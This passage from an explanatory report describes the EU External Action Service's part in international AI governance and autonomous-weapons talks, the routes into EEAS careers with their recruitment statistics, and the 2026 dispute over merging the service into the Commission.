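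A 2011 General Assembly resolution limits this role in New York. The Assembly votes on an EU proposal only if a member state asks, and the EU cannot co-sponsor a resolution. EU diplomats therefore need national diplomats to take these final steps.

Sweden and Zambia led the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact called for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work, and the General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in August 2025. The EU delegation could press for changes to the text, but an EU member state's ambassador was one of the two people in charge of drafting it.

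The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The EU's diplomats could only try to keep the member states united before the vote.

The Global Dialogue brings governments and other participants together to discuss AI policy, but it cannot make binding rules. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, so the EU delegations in both cities are involved. The EU prepares for such meetings in its regular talks with partner countries. In the International Digital Strategy, the European Commission and the High Representative promised to keep the Compact's follow-up from duplicating the work of existing bodies. Much of the resulting work is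 about procedure, including who may speak, which body reports to which, and whether a new forum repeats the work of an old one.

### Autonomous weapons

The EEAS has a more direct role in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Framework Convention excludes defence and the AI Act excludes military systems, so neither covers these weapons. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The EU takes part as an observer.

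EEAS officials work out the EU's statements with disarmament experts from the 27 governments, in a Council working group that an EEAS official chairs. The delegation in Geneva or an official from Brussels then delivers them. Over several years, the EU has maintained in these statements that humans must make the decisions to use lethal force, keep control of the weapons and remain accountable for them. The EU has also supported a "two-tier" approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

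The member states disagree about how far to go. Austria has campaigned for a binding treaty and led General Assembly resolutions on the subject. France and Germany at first promoted a political declaration and later backed the two-tier approach. Some governments near Russia are wary of limits that their own forces would obey but Russia's might not. Any member state can block a common position, so the EU's statements have been firmer on human control than on whether new rules should be legally binding. National diplomats can go further than the agreed EU line, so their speeches are often more interesting to write.

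On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference left open whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The decision gives the EEAS's disarmament staff a text to work on and a deadline. It also makes the split among member states harder to avoid, because a common EU position will eventually have to address the legal form. The conference works by consensus, so even a united EU could not secure a treaty if Russia or the United States firmly objected.

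### Who held the pen

No EEAS official wrote the draft of the international text in any of the four settings. That job usually went to a national official. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the committee that wrote the Framework Convention, and the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch took over the expert group on autonomous weapons in 2024. The EU is an observer in most of these bodies, which makes it hard for its diplomats to get such a job.

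The EEAS's drafting is one level down, on the position that the EU brings to the talks:

| Setting | Who led on the international text | Who prepared the EU's position | Who spoke or signed for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Committee with a Swiss chair | Commission, under a Council mandate | Commission |
| AI summits | Host governments | Mainly the Commission | Commission president or executive vice-president |
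| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | EU delegation, member states and Commission | Mostly the EU delegation |
| Autonomous weapons | Expert group with a Dutch chair | EEAS and member states | EEAS, including the Geneva delegation |

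## Ways in, competition for posts and the dispute over the service's future

The EEAS has no entrance exam of its own for new graduates, as many foreign ministries do. It fills its diplomatic posts with permanent EU officials and with diplomats on loan from the member states. Most other staff are on fixed-term contracts, secondments or local contracts. These are the usual terms:

| Route | Who can apply | How long it lasts | What it can lead to |
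|---|---|---|---|
| EU civil service competition | EU citizens with a degree; experience needed above AD5 | Permanent, after probation | A post in any EU institution |
| Transfer from the Commission | Permanent officials | Permanent | Management and ambassador posts |
| National foreign ministry | Diplomats with their ministry's backing | Four years, renewable to eight, exceptionally ten | Management posts, then a return home |
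| Seconded national expert | Mostly public employees in member states | Often two years at first, normally four at most | A return to the same employer |
| Contract agent, group IV | EU citizens with a degree | Up to six years in Brussels; can become indefinite in delegations | Internal competitions |
| Junior Professionals in Delegations | EU citizens early in their careers | About two years | Experience for contract posts and competitions |
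| Traineeship | Mainly EU citizens in Brussels; also others in delegations | About five months | Experience and contacts |
| Local agent | People who can work in the host country | Fixed-term or open-ended | Higher local grades |

### Competitions for permanent posts

The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) runs the competitions for the EU civil service. Successful candidates go on a reserve list from which the EEAS, the Commission and other institutions can recruit, but they are not guaranteed a job.

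The main competition for graduates is at grade AD5. The 2026 competition was the first since 2019. It required a degree of at least three years, awarded by 30 September 2026, but no work experience, according to EPSO's *AD5 graduate administrator competition is published now* (2026). In February, Euronews (2026) put the likely number of candidates at 50,000 to 60,000, for 1,490 places on the reserve list. By the deadline on 10 March, 174,727 people had applied, according to EPSO (2026), or about 117 for each place.

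The odds were even worse in 2019, when 22,644 candidates competed for 147 places. But when the list is ten times as long, more people compete for each vacancy afterwards.

The reasoning tests began on 9 November 2026. Candidates need at least 10 points out of 20 in verbal reasoning, and 10 out of 20 in numerical and abstract reasoning combined. Those who pass will take tests on the EU and digital skills in 2027, and write an essay. Anyone who missed the March deadline has to wait for the next competition, and the last gap between competitions was seven years.

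Nationality may also affect a candidate's chances. Italians made up 45% of the applicants, which is hard to reconcile with Commission hiring rules that favour underrepresented countries, according to Euronews' *EPSO* (2026). The EEAS compares each country's share of its staff with that country's share of the EU population, and makes a particular effort to reach candidates from underrepresented countries.

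A specialist information technology (IT) competition at grade AD7 offers much better odds. It drew 8,020 candidates for 782 places across four profiles, according to *What's coming up in July 2026* (2026) by EU Training, a company that helps people prepare for EU exams. Cloud computing and networks drew only 550 candidates for 166 places. The company did not expect tests before September. However, many IT specialists in the EU institutions build and run internal systems, so someone who wants to negotiate AI rules would probably still have to change jobs later.

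### Coming from the Commission or a national ministry

Commission officials can apply for EEAS vacancies without giving up their permanent status. They can also work abroad in the Commission's own delegation posts, which cover most digital policy. For someone who has passed a competition, a first job in DG CNECT may therefore be a better start than waiting for an opening in the EEAS.

National diplomats, who are hired as temporary agents, must hold between a third and 40% of AD posts. At the end of 2025 they held 32.4% of the 1,045 posts, down from 33.6% a year earlier, according to the EEAS. That is slightly below the minimum, which should help national candidates in the next few recruitment rounds. Every member state except Malta had at least one diplomat in these posts.

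National diplomats in the EEAS often hold senior posts. They held 28.6% of its 287 management jobs, mostly as heads or deputy heads of delegations. EU staff rules also require their home ministries to take them back immediately when they leave the EEAS, a level of security that few other routes offer.

Candidates need certificates from their ministry. The EEAS changed its requirements for these certificates after a 2023 judgment of the EU's General Court, *TJ v EEAS*. Officials from digital or justice ministries should check early whether they count as members of their country's diplomatic service. If not, a secondment is more realistic.

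Permanent officials and national diplomats both have to rotate between posts, in principle every four years for AD staff. In the 2025 exercise for Brussels, the EEAS invited 103 AD staff to choose among 91 posts, and most got their first or second choice. Generalists may enjoy rotating, but an AI specialist could have to leave the subject just as their contacts become useful.

### Secondments and contract posts

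The EEAS had 585 seconded national experts, of whom 319 were civilians. The service advertises vacant posts to all member states. For 400 of the experts, the member state paid the salary and the EEAS paid allowances, work travel and accident insurance. Member states covered nearly all the costs of the other 185. A candidate therefore needs an employer willing to pay them while they work elsewhere, and it is worth asking about this before looking at vacancies. The EEAS was due to propose new rules for these experts in 2026, so the terms may change.

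Contract posts are easier for outsiders to get. The number of contract agents has almost doubled since 2011, from 324 to 640, while the number of AD staff has grown by about a fifth. The EEAS published 136 contract posts in 2025, 101 of them in Brussels. They covered all four function groups and included jobs for drivers, secretaries and finance staff, so only some were policy jobs.

Candidates usually register in an EPSO database called CAST and take tests once a department has shortlisted them. EU Training's *EPSO Competitions 2026* (2026) describes CAST as a "back-door route" that suits people with relevant experience. CAST has several test dates a year, unlike the AD5 competition.

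The main weakness is that many of these contracts end after six years. Internal competitions give some contract and temporary agents a way to become permanent. The EEAS held its first round in 2023 and opened a second in 2025, for grade AD6 and two grades of support staff. More than 400 people applied, and the final phase was planned for 2026. If the EEAS keeps holding a round every two years, a contract agent might get two or three chances, but it has not promised to do so.

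### Junior posts, traineeships and local jobs

The Junior Professionals in Delegations programme is the closest thing to a graduate scheme. Its eighth round began in January 2026 with 76 people, 36 in EEAS sections of delegations and 40 in Commission sections, which are also worth considering for someone interested in AI. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Luxembourg paid for 13 extra places in the previous round, out of 67 in total, which gave their citizens an advantage. That round ran from 2023 to September 2025, so the ninth may not start until about 2028.

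The EEAS took 60 trainees in Brussels in 2025 through the Commission's Blue Book scheme. It also typically takes about ten master's students from the European University Institute in Florence and awards a traineeship for the best final thesis at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute with its main campus in Bruges.

Delegations took many more trainees, with 439 in 100 places. All but 24 of these traineeships were funded. They lasted 163 days on average, which is long enough to see how a delegation works but rarely long enough to follow a whole negotiation. A traineeship in a political section might involve no digital work, so applicants interested in AI have reason to ask which section they would join.

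Local agents are the largest group, with 1,634 people. Delegations recruited 177 in 2025, while 195 left after an average of 12 years. Promotion is mostly within the local grades. In the same year, 18 local agents won a post in a higher group by competing with outside candidates.

### The European Diplomatic Academy

The EEAS launched the European Diplomatic Academy in 2022 as a pilot project with the College of Europe. It trains mainly junior diplomats from national ministries, along with some EU staff. Participants study EU foreign policy and get to know colleagues from other countries, which is useful if they later have to negotiate texts with 26 other governments.

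The Academy does not guarantee a job in the EEAS. National diplomats normally go back to their ministries afterwards and have to apply for EEAS vacancies like everyone else. The EU has no diplomatic corps with its own entry exam and career path, although the EEAS has described the Academy's participants as "a future corps of European diplomats". For most people without a job in a ministry or an EU institution, the Academy is not a route into the EEAS.

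### What is open to people without EU citizenship

Permanent, temporary and contract posts are normally open only to EU citizens. Some British officials and contract agents still work for the EEAS, but their number fell by 19% in 2025.

The realistic options for non-EU citizens are local agent posts and traineeships in delegations. In 2025, 185 of the 439 delegation trainees (42%) were not EU citizens. Secondment is possible in a few cases, usually under an agreement with the person's government or with an international organisation. Three Norwegians and one Swiss expert were working in the EEAS on this basis. An American or Indian who wants a long career in AI diplomacy should probably look first at their own foreign ministry or at the UN.

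### A worked example: the 2025 rotation

Most EEAS posts in delegations come up in the yearly rotation exercise. The 2025 round included 61 AD posts below management level and drew 378 applicants:

| Where applicants came from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 156 | 41% |
| EEAS (76 officials, 31 temporary agents) | 107 | 28% |
| Commission | 104 | 28% |
| Others | 11 | 3% |

There were about six applicants per post, fewer than in the AD5 competition, but almost all of them already worked for a member state, the Commission or the EEAS. The EEAS gives no breakdown of who won the posts. If each group had won them in proportion to its size, the 11 applicants classed as "others" would have received about two of the 61. Some of the 11 may have come from other EU institutions, so the number of outsiders who won posts could be close to zero.

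Young applicants face a further obstacle in that few staff are in the lowest AD grades. Only 30 of the 1,045 AD staff were at AD5 and 20 at AD6, together less than 5%. The most common grade was AD12, with 212 people. None of the permanent officials or temporary agents was under 30.

An outsider's most realistic plan is therefore to get a job in the Commission or a national foreign ministry and apply to the EEAS from there some years later. Retirements may open up posts, since 62% of EEAS officials are over 50 and many will leave in the next 15 years. However, the service is short of money and its AD staff shrank slightly in 2025, so it may not replace everyone who retires.

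### How the routes compare for three kinds of applicant

A new graduate should not rely on the AD5 competition alone, even if they applied in time. A traineeship lets them find out with little commitment whether the work suits them, and the junior professionals programme is better if a round is open. For a long diplomatic career, the entrance exam of a national foreign ministry may be the best choice. It leads to the posts reserved for national diplomats and offers a career in AI diplomacy even if the EEAS never hires them. Someone who cares more about AI than diplomacy should apply for contract posts in the AI Office or elsewhere in DG CNECT.

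**A technical AI specialist** has little reason to start at AD5. Existing expertise counts in recruitment for contract posts, which have included the AI policy job in San Francisco. A specialist at a public body, such as a national cyber security agency, can ask for a secondment and keep their job at home. The EEAS needs technical specialists mostly in security and defence. The service is a poor choice for someone who wants to continue doing research, because technical knowledge soon becomes dated when a diplomat has no time to maintain it.

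**National officials** have the best chances of getting a post. Diplomats can apply in the rotation, and 144 of the 303 applicants for the 42 management posts in that year's round came from member states. Officials from other ministries can come as seconded experts. Both groups have reason to ask first how their ministry treats people who return from Brussels, because a guaranteed job on return may not be a good one.

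### Cuts and reinforcements in the delegations

The new network of delegations took effect in September 2026. In the ten that keep only a minimal staff, a neighbouring delegation or headquarters covers work beyond core diplomacy, according to a written answer by High Representative Kaja Kallas reported in *Ten EU delegations around world to see their missions reduced* (Gessant, 2026). The six reinforced delegations include Côte d'Ivoire, Fiji and Barbados. The regional experts there work on infrastructure investment, migration, stability and communication. Digital policy is not listed, although some of the infrastructure is digital.

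Permanent officials can move to another post when a delegation shrinks, but local agents have much less protection. When the Commission moved finance and contract work from six delegations in the Western Balkans to Brussels, 27 local employees lost their jobs despite efforts to retrain or redeploy them.

### The dispute over the service's future

A larger threat to the EEAS emerged in June 2026, when the Financial Times reported that France and Germany were discussing a radical reorganisation to improve the EU's response to crises (relayed in European Pravda's *FT*, 2026). A French paper set out three options. Kallas defended the service in front of its staff the same day.

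Germany then proposed to turn the EEAS back into a department of the Commission. According to Wax (2026), in *Von der Leyen aurait tout à gagner du projet allemand pour le SEAE*, Kallas would coordinate more policies, from humanitarian aid and development to defence and even trade, but would work fully under Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The argument for the change is that it would end rivalry between the two institutions, which is somewhat persuasive on AI, where their work overlaps.

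A joint Franco-German paper, dated August, kept the idea of moving much of the service into the Commission but also showed where the two governments differ. According to Euractiv's *Qui contrôle la politique étrangère ?* (2026), the joint paper would make Kallas an executive vice-president of the Commission, which Germany's own paper did not propose. It would also extend the quota for national diplomats to the foreign policy staff of the Commission's secretariat-general. That would give national governments more influence inside the Commission, as France wants.

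Kallas rejected the plan after foreign ministers discussed it in Ireland on 2 September. She said there was broad support for the current set-up and that the Commission should stop duplicating the EEAS's work. She doubted that new powers inside the Commission would mean much while someone above her took the real decisions. Two people briefed on the meeting said the ministers reacted with a mixture of puzzlement and indifference, according to Euractiv's *Kallas repousse le projet allemand de démanteler le SEAE* (2026).

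#### The legal obstacles

In June, European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026) reported that a quick decision was unlikely because radical reform would require treaty change. Euractiv's *Révélation : le plan Berlin-Paris pour un SEAE « mis à l'écart »* (2026) reported that Berlin and Paris want to avoid such a change.

How far they can go is debatable. Article 27 of the Treaty on European Union provides for a European External Action Service to assist the High Representative, so abolishing it would require a treaty change. The Council can reorganise the service without one, but only by unanimous vote, on a proposal from the High Representative and with the Commission's consent. This puts Kallas, as High Representative, in a strong position, along with any government that opposes the plan.

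Germany also wants to end national vetoes in foreign policy. Ten other countries supported it in September, but the eleven fell short of a qualified majority. German foreign minister Johann Wadephul called a ministerial conference on the subject in Berlin for 2 December. EU leaders can extend majority voting without changing the treaty, but only by unanimous agreement, and not to decisions with military or defence implications. Common positions on autonomous weapons might therefore still need the agreement of all 27 governments.

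#### The position in December 2026

At the start of December the EEAS was still a separate service, and EU leaders were due to debate its future before the end of the year. The question had become linked to negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which Euractiv expected to reach a decisive stage at a summit that month.

Kallas's position had weakened by then. On 13 November the leaders chose seven people to represent Europe in peace talks on Ukraine, including von der Leyen and the foreign ministers of France and Germany or their delegates, but not Kallas. Keating (2026), in the opinion piece *EU foreign policy died in Dublin on Friday*, argues that this leaves the future of the whole service uncertain. The leaders' doubts were partly about Kallas's stance on Russia, so they do not necessarily want to close the service. But a High Representative without their confidence will find it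 harder to resist a merger.

#### What a merger could mean for staff

Permanent officials have the least to fear from a merger of the EEAS into the Commission. The same staff rules apply in both institutions, and many officials moved from the Commission to the EEAS when the EU created the service. Permanent officials would probably keep their grades and pay, but some could lose management posts where the two institutions do the same work. EPSO's reserve lists serve both institutions, so passing a competition would still be useful after a merger.

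National diplomats would keep their access if governments adopted the quota in the Franco-German paper, and might gain access to new posts in the Commission. Contract agents have less job security, because an institution that wants to save money can let their contracts expire. Seconded experts could also lose their posts early, but they have employers to return to.

A merger with the Commission could bring the EEAS's digital diplomats into the same institution as the AI Office, which might make it easier for staff to move between digital diplomacy and the AI Office. It could also leave fewer jobs if the Commission decided that DG CNECT's international staff already covered the work.
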